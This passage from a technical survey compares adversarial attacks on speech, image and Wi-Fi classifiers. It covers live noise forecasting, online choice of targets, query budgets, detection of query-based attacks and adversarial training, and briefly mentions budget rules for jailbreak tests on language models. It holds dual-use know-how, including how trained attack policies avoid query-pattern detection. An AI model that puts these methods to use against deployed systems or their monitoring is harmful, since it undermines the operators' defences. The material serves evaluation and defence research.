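Gong and colleagues tested this approach on a speech model that recognises ten commands, such as "yes", "stop" and "left", in one-second recordings. Their attacker can query the model without limit during training and see its scores, but doesn't know how it works inside.

The noise consists of five bursts of 0.01 seconds each. Their loudness is fixed and each burst has a constant value, so the policy chooses only when to emit each one. This is a far smaller problem than choosing 16,000 values, and it suits a real loudspeaker, which couldn't produce isolated changes to single measurements.

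Learning from the reward alone would be difficult because the reward comes only after the last burst, and the model's scores for an unfinished word aren't a reliable substitute. Gong and colleagues therefore use imitation learning, training the policy to copy an offline search that has access to the complete recording.

The search uses differential evolution, which keeps a group of candidate solutions and combines them to make new ones. With 10 candidates and 75 rounds, it takes about 750 queries to find five burst times for one recording. Gong and colleagues describe a training set of over 20,000 recordings, which would take about 15 million queries. The attacker has to make these queries beforehand to avoid making any during the live attack.

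They then train a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward. At each point in a recording, the network learns to predict the expert's five times from the audio so far. During an attack, it updates its predictions every 0.01 seconds and emits a burst as soon as the predicted time has arrived or passed.

With bursts at the highest amplitude, the live attack changed the model's answer for 43.5% of recordings, compared with 90.5% for the best offline attack. At most amplitudes, the live attack succeeded 30% to 50% as often as the offline attack. These recordings were new to the attacker, but the speech model had trained on them. On a second test set, which was new to both, the live attack succeeded up to 42.2% of the time, so it doesn't depend on the model having trained on the recordings.

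The live attack clearly did better than random noise. A harder comparison would be the best fixed schedule, which places bursts at the same five times in every recording and is the universal perturbation for this problem. Gong and colleagues don't report this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 43.5% comes from adapting to the speech. They also added the noise digitally, without modelling how sound weakens and distorts as it travels through a room.

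### Why the live attack falls short

The attack could succeed less often because the attacker acts too early or because it predicts the expert's times badly even with the full recording. Gong and colleagues measured both effects. The bursts came an average of 0.1135 seconds away from the expert's times. With the full recording, the network's predictions were still off by 0.1091 seconds, so having to act early added only about 0.004 seconds to the average error.

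This suggests that most of the shortfall comes from replacing a search with a prediction, a loss that any trained generator has compared with a perfect search. An error of 0.11 seconds is large here because it is 11 times the length of a burst. But Gong and colleagues didn't measure how often the attack would succeed with the network's final predictions, so the shortfall may divide differently when measured in success rates instead of seconds. A few badly mistimed bursts could matter more than many small errors.

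Acting early clearly affects some recordings. In one detailed example, the network's predictions settled only after it had heard half of the speech, and by then it had already emitted three of the five bursts. The silence before the word contains no useful information, and the predictions changed little during it.

The expert is also inconsistent because differential evolution relies on random choices. It can return different burst times for the same recording, and no network can predict which ones. Using more candidates and rounds makes the results more consistent but takes more queries.

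Uncertainty about the future causes a similar problem. Suppose the expert emits a burst at 0.3 seconds for "stop" and at 0.7 seconds for "go", and the attacker can't yet tell which word is coming. Gong and colleagues' network learns by regression, like the network that predicts NATTACK's starting point. If both words are equally likely, it therefore predicts a burst at 0.5 seconds, which may work for neither. Training directly on whether the noise works would avoid this.

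### Forecasting noise for live speech

Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021), in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, train directly on the damage that the noise causes. They want to protect people from eavesdropping by playing quiet noise that prevents a speech-recognition model from transcribing a conversation. Their network $g_\theta$ listens to the last two seconds of speech and outputs half a second of noise to play later. Training maximises

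$$\mathbb{E}_{(x_t,\, y_t)}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_t + g_\theta(x_{t-r-\delta})),\; y_t\big)\Big],$$

where $f$ is the speech model, $y_t$ is the correct text and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error. The noise lasts $r$ seconds, and $\delta$ is the delay before it starts. In the main tests both are 0.5 seconds, so the network's latest information is half a second old when the noise begins and a full second old when it ends.

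The network only has to find noise that works on most of what the speaker might say next, which is much easier than predicting the speech itself. Chiquier and colleagues describe this as hedging a bet.

They measured the word error rate of the DeepSpeech model. This is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, so it can exceed 100%.

| Noise | Word error rate |
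|---|---|
| None | 11.3% |
| White noise at the same volume | 12.8% |
| PGD on past speech, played over later speech | 20.5% |
| Forecasting network | 80.2% |
| PGD on the speech it is added to | 100.9% |

The two PGD rows show that a perturbation is very effective on the speech it was computed for but loses most of its effect when the attacker plays it over the speech that follows. Even the late result is overstated, because PGD takes more than three seconds to compute and Chiquier and colleagues ignored that time. Their own network takes 0.014 seconds to compute each half-second of noise, so meeting the deadline is much easier than forecasting the speech.

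The forecasting network causes about 77% as many additional errors as PGD does when PGD has the actual speech. Gong and colleagues' attack achieved at best about half of the offline success rate, but the tasks and measures are too different to show that direct training is better. Chiquier and colleagues also had white-box access to their target during training, while Gong and colleagues had only their target's scores.

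Chiquier and colleagues tested whether the network responds to its input by playing noise made for one speaker over another's speech. The word error rate fell from 80.2% to 35.0%, so the network does use its input, unlike the generators that learned to add almost the same pattern to every picture. But 35.0% is still three times the normal error rate, so part of the noise works for different speakers and sentences. Swapping also changes the timing of the noise, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the words from that of their rhythm.

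Longer words were easier to disrupt than short ones such as "the". Chiquier and colleagues suggest that long words have more structure to predict, since the attacker hears the beginning before the end. The effect was much smaller on a speech model that the network hadn't trained against, where the word error rate rose from 3.8% to 28.0%. *VSMask* (2023) also forecasts noise, but for another privacy problem, protecting live speech from programs that synthesise a person's voice.

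### Hiding movement from Wi-Fi devices

A person moving through a room changes how radio signals travel, and a device can use these changes to recognise activities such as walking or falling. It measures them by comparing the preamble, a known signal at the start of each Wi-Fi packet, with the signal it receives. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAW, an attack that runs in the router and alters the preamble to make the device misidentify the activity.

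The router has to send each perturbation before the activity is complete. It also gets no feedback on whether the device recognised the activity, so it has no reward from which to learn by trial and error during live use. Kim and colleagues therefore use imitation, as Gong and colleagues did, but without querying the target.

The attackers train their own activity classifier and use its gradients to compute perturbations for complete recordings of activities. They then train a policy to produce similar perturbations from the five most recent measurements, which cover a tenth of a second at 50 measurements per second.

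GRAW uses generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a second network to distinguish the policy's perturbations from the expert's. The policy learns to fool this network, much as AdvGAN's generator learns to fool its discriminator. Ordinary imitation would instead train the policy to match each expert perturbation as closely as possible. GAIL could avoid the averaging problem in the example with "stop" and "go", because the second network would easily recognise a time halfway between the expert's two choices as fake.

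Kim and colleagues chose GAIL mainly because ordinary imitation often works poorly in new environments. To test this, they trained the attacks where obstacles blocked the direct path between router and device, then ran them where the path was clear. Ordinary imitation needed about twice GRAW's perturbation amplitude to reduce the classifier's accuracy by 75%. But when the device filtered its measurements with a standard statistical method, ordinary imitation did better than GRAW.

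In many imitation problems, small mistakes take the learner into situations that the expert never faced, where it makes larger mistakes. GRAW doesn't have this problem because its perturbations affect neither the person's movement nor the router's own measurements, so the action doesn't influence the next observation, as in DBAR. GAIL's advantage in the new setting therefore probably comes from better generalisation.

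Having no access to future input may help GRAW in one way. An attack that has the complete recording concentrates its perturbation on the most important moments, but the device may analyse a different stretch of time than the attacker expected. GRAW lacks the later input needed to identify those moments, so it spreads its perturbation more evenly and works whenever the device starts measuring.

In a live test with radio equipment, GRAW took 0.6 milliseconds to compute each perturbation, well within the 20 milliseconds between measurements. Perturbations with about 63% of the preamble's amplitude reduced the device's accuracy by more than half, while 99.7% of packets still arrived correctly. With perturbations at about 71% of the preamble's amplitude, 96.3% of packets arrived correctly. These perturbations are large compared with those in image attacks, but the router changes only the preamble,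 and the Wi-Fi connection has to work but doesn't have to look natural.

Kim and colleagues call this relative fall in accuracy the attack success ratio. If accuracy drops from 90% to 45%, the ratio is 50%. It equals the attack success rate on inputs the device originally classified correctly, but only if the attack never corrects a wrong answer.

GRAW isn't ready for ordinary routers because their chips don't let users alter the preamble. Routers also can't detect when a device is secretly tracking someone, so users would have to turn GRAW on when they want privacy.

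### Choosing which inputs to attack

An attacker facing a stream of whole inputs must also choose which ones to attack. A defender who keeps records may notice too many attacks, so the attacker might want to target only the inputs on which it is most likely to succeed. Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adversarial Attacks*, study an attacker who may attack $k$ of the next $n$ inputs. Each decision is final, because the attacker cannot return to an input after letting it through.

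This is a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one by one and must accept or reject each before seeing the next. For each input, the attacker computes a perturbation, estimates its value, such as the error it causes in a substitute model, and then decides whether to use it. Unlike in DBAR, each decision affects later ones, because every attack used leaves one fewer for later inputs.

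Mladenovic and colleagues' algorithm, VIRTUAL+, records the $k$ highest values in the first part of the stream without attacking. It then attacks any input whose value exceeds the lowest on this list. The new value replaces the lowest, so the threshold rises with each attack.

Suppose the attacker may attack two of eight inputs, whose values in order of arrival are 0.3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 0.55 and 0.8. The attacker watches the first three and puts the two highest values, 0.6 and 0.5, on the list. The fourth input is below 0.5, so the attacker doesn't attack it. The fifth is above 0.5, so the attacker attacks it and changes the list to 0.7 and 0.6. The sixth is above 0.6, so the attacker uses the second attack on it. The two attacked inputs have a total value of 1.6, and the best possible pair, 0.9 and 0.8, has a total of 1.7.

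For long streams in random order, VIRTUAL+ guarantees an average of at least 42.7% of the best possible total when $k=2$ and 47.7% when $k=4$. For $k=2$, Mladenovic and colleagues' formula is highest when the attacker watches about 38% of the stream before attacking.

In their experiments, VIRTUAL+ did much better than these guarantees. They used FGSM on substitute models to attack CIFAR-10 classifiers, choosing 1,000 images from the test set. Attacks on randomly chosen images fooled ordinary classifiers 59% of the time. Choosing with VIRTUAL+ raised this to 85%, close to the 87% achieved by an attacker who knew every attack's true value in advance. Against adversarially trained classifiers, VIRTUAL+ raised the rate from 33% to 92%.

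These gains come entirely from choosing easier inputs, since the perturbations are the same. A model can therefore resist attacks on most inputs and still be vulnerable to an attacker who needs only a few successes. For the same reason, these rates aren't comparable to success rates over all inputs.

The results for PGD on ordinary MNIST classifiers are harder to trust because random choice succeeded 68% of the time and the supposedly optimal choice only 50%. That shouldn't be possible if both used the same attacks on the same models.

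The guarantees also depend on inputs arriving in random order, which the experiments ensured by shuffling the test images. Live video isn't shuffled, and easy frames may come in long runs. If a car leaves a dark tunnel just after the attacker has finished watching, every new frame might look easier to attack than those on the list. The attacker would use up all the attempts within the first second, even if much better opportunities came a minute later.

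## Comparing the costs and what each attack measures

An attacker on live input often has to prepare in advance because there is no time to search. An attacker with more time can either prepare in advance or search on each input, and which takes less work depends mainly on how many inputs the attacker wants to alter.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose training takes $T$ queries and the trained attacker then makes $a$ queries per input, while a separate search makes $s$. For $N$ inputs the totals are $T + aN$ and $sN$, so training is cheaper once

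$$N > \frac{T}{s-a}.$$

Training an attacker reduces the total number of queries only if the number of inputs attacked exceeds the number of training queries divided by the number of queries saved on each input. If the trained attacker saves no queries per input, training never reduces the total.

Suppose a policy takes one million queries to train and none afterwards. RIBA, which searches separately for each image, averages 107 queries per image on CIFAR-10. The policy uses fewer queries in total only if the attacker targets more than about 9,300 images ($1{,}000{,}000/107$), which is almost the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

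That calculation treats the two attacks as equally successful. If the policy succeeds on a share $p$ of the inputs and the search on a share $q$, the policy's cost per success is lower once

$$N > \frac{T}{(p/q)\,s - a}.$$

Context-aware DBAR succeeded about 50% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 60% on CIFAR-100. If we use the midpoint, $p = 0.55$, for DBAR and 100% for RIBA, the break-even point rises to about 17,000 images.

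These figures come from attacks on different models with different levels of access. RIBA used the target's scores and attacked a ResNet-18, while DBAR used only labels and attacked a ResNet20. The figure of a million is a guess, because Huang and colleagues do not report the total.

An attacker who sees only labels would have to compare the policy with a search that needs more queries. On a similar network, HopSkipJump's median perturbation was below DBAR's limit of 0.04 after 1,000 queries, so it had fooled the model within that limit on more than half of the images. If a search takes 1,000 queries per image and succeeds as often as the policy, the policy uses fewer queries in total once the attacker has more than 1,000 images. If the search takes all 20,000 queries that Huang and colleagues allowed for context-free DBAR, that threshold falls to 50 images.

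An attacker can also try the policy first and search only where it fails. If the images where it fails are no harder to attack than average, this also breaks even at about 17,000 images, ignoring the queries that check whether the policy worked. But a policy probably succeeds mostly on easy images, where a search takes few queries. Half of RIBA's attacks on CIFAR-10 took 50 queries or fewer. A policy that succeeded on only that half would save at most 25 queries per image on average, so the attacker would need at least 40,000 images to break even.

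### What one agent cost to train

Domico and colleagues do not report how many queries their agents made in training, but their settings allow a rough estimate. In the March 2025 version of their paper, PPO runs 32 copies of the attack in parallel with a rollout length of 4,096 steps, and each step takes one query. If every copy completes 4,096 steps before the policy changes, one update takes 131,072 queries.

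The November revision reports 1,200 training updates but gives no rollout length. With the earlier settings, training one agent would have taken about 157 million queries if each of the 32 copies ran for 4,096 steps per update, or about 4.9 million if 4,096 was the total for all copies. Both estimates would be ten times smaller if an "update" means one of the ten passes PPO makes through each batch of data.

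The March version trained for 5,000 episodes. The median successful attack took 1,279 queries at the beginning of training and 831 at the end. At around 1,000 queries per episode, training would have taken about five million queries.

The November agent saved the most queries against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where its Max Loss version used 91 fewer queries per successful attack than Square Attack. At that rate, the agent would need about 55,000 successful attacks to make up for five million training queries, and 1.7 million attacks to make up for 157 million. In two of the six tests, the trained agent used more queries than Square Attack, so it could never make up for its training queries.

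These estimates count every training query as overhead, which is too harsh if the attacker also wants to fool the model on the training images. Domico and colleagues describe attacking during training as one of two ways to use their method, and in March they compared this use with Square Attack over a stream of 5,000 images. Square Attack's success rate was 69.1% throughout. The agents' success rate, averaged over both versions, rose from 65.6% in the first 100 episodes to 82.2% in the last 100, with perturbations of similar size. If the rise was steady, the agents fooled the model on about 240 more images than Square Attack did. But they never needed fewer queries per success than Square Attack, whose median was 784.

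### The dispute over pretraining

Domico and colleagues want the attacker to learn from experience. They consider a sustained attack, in which Square Attack does no better on its five-thousandth image than on its first. Krone and colleagues start afresh on every image and consider an attacker who may care about "very few select images" instead of thousands.

The break-even formula explains much of this disagreement. Someone who wants to get one photograph past a filter has $N = 1$ and is better off searching, but $N$ may be large enough to justify training if they upload altered photographs every day for a year. Krone and colleagues describe the usual aim of research on black-box attacks, and their description doesn't rule out an attacker with that many photographs.

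How much an attacker can learn remains an empirical question. Where the attacker learns by querying the target, the evidence so far favours Krone and colleagues, because the agents use only slightly fewer queries than Square Attack, or more. The best case for pretraining is CG-Attack, which learned on other classifiers and often fooled a new one with its first query. Its training makes no queries to the target, so $T = 0$ and it saves queries from the first image onwards. But the attacker needs suitable models and data, and CG-Attack lost much of its advantage when the target differed from the models it had trained on.

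*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, treats such resources as part of the threat model, the description of what an attacker knows and can do. It classifies attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, what the target returns, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. It also considers access to pretrained models. Under this scheme, both sides of the dispute have acceptable threat models, but it is a mistake to compare attacks across threat models as if the resources were equal.

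### What a fair comparison has to report

Suya and colleagues found papers that compared a new attack with older ones that had fewer resources. In one case, they gave the older attack the same kind of help from substitute models, and the result overturned the newer paper's claim that its attack was better. A comparison between a trained policy and Square Attack has the same problem if it doesn't count the resources used to train the policy.

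A comparison should therefore first report the number of training queries, including any used for tuning, separately from the queries made for each new input. RIBA needs no training, but its average of 107 queries excludes those used to choose its settings. There is a precedent for separate counts in research on language models, where *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a testing toolbox, records queries, elapsed time and computing operations, and separates the resources used to find a prompt from those used to sample the model's answers.

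Attacks also need equal query budgets. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, set out rules for this in tests of whether language models answer harmful requests:

- Every attack gets the same maximum number of calls to the target.
- Each response counts as one call, even if several come back in a batch.
- A failed attack counts as having used the whole budget.
- The success rate appears for every budget up to the maximum.

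The last rule matters because the ranking of attacks can change with the budget. In one of their tests, one attack led another by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls but trailed it by 91.5% to 96.0% after 100.

The other rules would change several results for image attacks. RLAB's ranking of patches would count in full. Counting RIBA's failures would raise its average against the adversarially trained classifier from 1,117 queries to about 8,400.

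A learned attack also needs to be tested on held-out inputs, and both attacks need to be compared under the same limit on perturbation size, ideally at several limits. Suya and colleagues note that attacks that estimate gradients tend to do better at finding the smallest perturbation, while gradient-free attacks tend to do better under a fixed limit, so which attack performs better can depend on the measure used.

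The attacks with reinforcement learning meet these requirements unevenly:

| Attack | Training queries | Test on new inputs | Comparison at equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware DBAR | Not reported | Not reported | None |
| RL Max Loss | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| RLAB | Not reported | Yes | Partly |
| RIBA | None, apart from tuning | Not applicable | Yes |

A shared benchmark can provide common images and models for comparing attacks. *BlackboxBench* (2023) runs its query-based attacks on six CIFAR-10 classifiers and eight ImageNet classifiers. Five of these 14 classifiers are adversarially trained. But the benchmark tests query-based and transfer-based attacks on different sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, so small differences between the two groups' results may come from the images.

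### What success and failure say about robustness

Let $d(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's label for the input $x$. A successful attack with perturbation $\eta$ proves that $d(x) \le \|\eta\|$, but a failed attack proves nothing about $d(x)$, because a better attack might have succeeded within the same limit.

The same holds for a whole test set. If $V$ is the share of inputs that some perturbation within the limit would make the model misclassify, then

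$$V \ge \text{share fooled by attack } A \text{ or attack } B$$

for any two attacks. An evaluator should therefore run several attacks and count an input as vulnerable if any of them succeeds.

A policy's failures are especially weak evidence that a model is safe, because a policy can also fail for other reasons, such as poor training. On CIFAR-10, context-aware DBAR succeeded only about half the time against a network that context-free DBAR fooled on every image. The two attacks may have had different limits on perturbation size, but an evaluator who had run only the policy could easily have mistaken its failures for robustness in the network.

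A search on each input usually gives a tighter estimate, because it can use its whole budget on that input, but a failed search doesn't prove that the input is safe. Krone and colleagues tested attacks on 100 images with the adversarially trained classifier. Judging by FGSM alone, 87% of the images would have seemed safe, but RIBA and PGD each fooled the model on 18, so at most 82% were. Krone and colleagues do not report whether these were the same 18 images. If the two sets did not overlap, 36 of the 100 would be vulnerable. To prove that an input is safe, an evaluator has to show mathematically that no perturbation within the limit changes the label.

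A trained policy is the better tool for estimating the risk from an attacker who has prepared and gets one attempt at each new input. In an invented example, a search fools two models on every test image, while a trained policy fools the first on 10% of the images and the second on 60%. The search results are the same for both models, but the second has weaknesses that carry over from one input to another. It is therefore in more danger from a live attack, though its developer might be able to find what the fooled images have in common and fix those weaknesses.

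The 60% is only a lower bound on that risk, since an attacker with more data or a better network might do better. It is also an average over many inputs, so if the developer needs to know whether a particular road sign is vulnerable, a search on that sign is far more informative.

### What the defender can see

A search leaves a recognisable trace. If every query stays within the limit $\epsilon$ of the benign input, the triangle inequality gives

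$$\|(x+\eta_1)-(x+\eta_2)\|_\infty \le \|\eta_1\|_\infty + \|\eta_2\|_\infty \le 2\epsilon$$

for any two queries. At RIBA's limit of 8/255, no colour value differs by more than about 0.06 between any two of its queries. Two unrelated photographs almost always differ by much more than that somewhere. A detector can store a compact summary of each recent query, compare new queries with the stored ones and raise an alarm when one customer sends too many close matches. He and colleagues give this kind of exposure as a reason to count calls to the target, because repeated adversarial queries can trigger rate limits, abuse detection and action against the account.

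The defender has to decide how many near-copies should trigger an alarm. Honest customers also send near-copies, for example when they retake a photograph, and a video camera sends 30 similar frames every second. An alarm after 20 near-copies would sound before more than half of RIBA's attacks on CIFAR-10 succeed, since their median is 50 queries. Square Attack's median against an ImageNet ResNet-50 is 11 queries, so a defender there would need a lower threshold and have to accept more false alarms.

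An attacker whose policy needs no queries at attack time sends the service only one altered version of each picture. The pictures differ from one another as much as any customer's do, so there is no run of similar queries to detect. Returning misleading scores doesn't help at this stage either, because the attacker no longer uses the scores.

The defender may still have two signals. If the attacker trained the policy on the service itself, a million training queries are much easier to notice than 107. If the policy has learned to add nearly the same pattern to every picture, as some generators did, the defender can look for that pattern. Without either signal, the defender has to rely on the model's robustness to the perturbation.

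### Adversarial training against learned attackers

In principle, a model that resists every perturbation within the limit also resists every policy, because a policy can only choose among those perturbations. A defender can therefore train on examples from a strong search without knowing which policy the attacker will use. Results for two learned attacks fit this reasoning, though the protection was incomplete. An adversarially trained MNIST classifier kept about 89% accuracy under AdvGAN, and CG-Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from nearly 100% to about 60% against an adversarially trained model.

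Sarkar and colleagues retrained classifiers for five more epochs, or passes through the training data, on adversarial examples from RLAB, a learned attacker, and did the same with SimBA and Square Attack. They then attacked each retrained ResNet-50 with the other two methods, using the same 1,000 test samples. The table gives the model's error rate, so lower is better for the defender.

| Attack | Model retrained on | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on Caltech-101 |
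|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | Square Attack | 99.80% | 2.15% |
| SimBA | RLAB | 7.81% | 1.37% |
| Square Attack | SimBA | 55.83% | 32.77% |
| Square Attack | RLAB | 51.61% | 28.75% |
| RLAB | SimBA | 88.60% | 75.00% |
| RLAB | Square Attack | 97.80% | 75.04% |

Sarkar and colleagues contrast the 7.81% error of the RLAB-trained model under SimBA with the 88.60% error of the SimBA-trained model under RLAB. The two models differ in training but also face different attacks, so the contrast may only show that RLAB is the stronger attack. Comparing models under the same attack is fairer. Under Square Attack, retraining on RLAB's examples beats retraining on SimBA's by about four percentage points on each dataset. Under SimBA, retraining on RLAB's examples beats retraining on Square Attack's by 92 points on CIFAR-10 but by less than one on Caltech-101.

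They also report that the RLAB-trained ResNet-50 is less affected by random damage to images, such as noise and blur. Its error rose by 6 percentage points on a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 13 for the best of three other training methods. Random damage is a much weaker test than an attacker who chooses the perturbation.

The table has no result for RLAB against the model retrained on RLAB's examples, so it doesn't show whether the defence stops the attack it was trained on. Sarkar and colleagues report that RLAB needed more steps and larger perturbations against the retrained model on both datasets, so retraining at least made the attack harder. A complete test would also let the attacker train a new policy against the retrained model. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a new universal perturbation against a retrained model, it still changed 76% of the labels.
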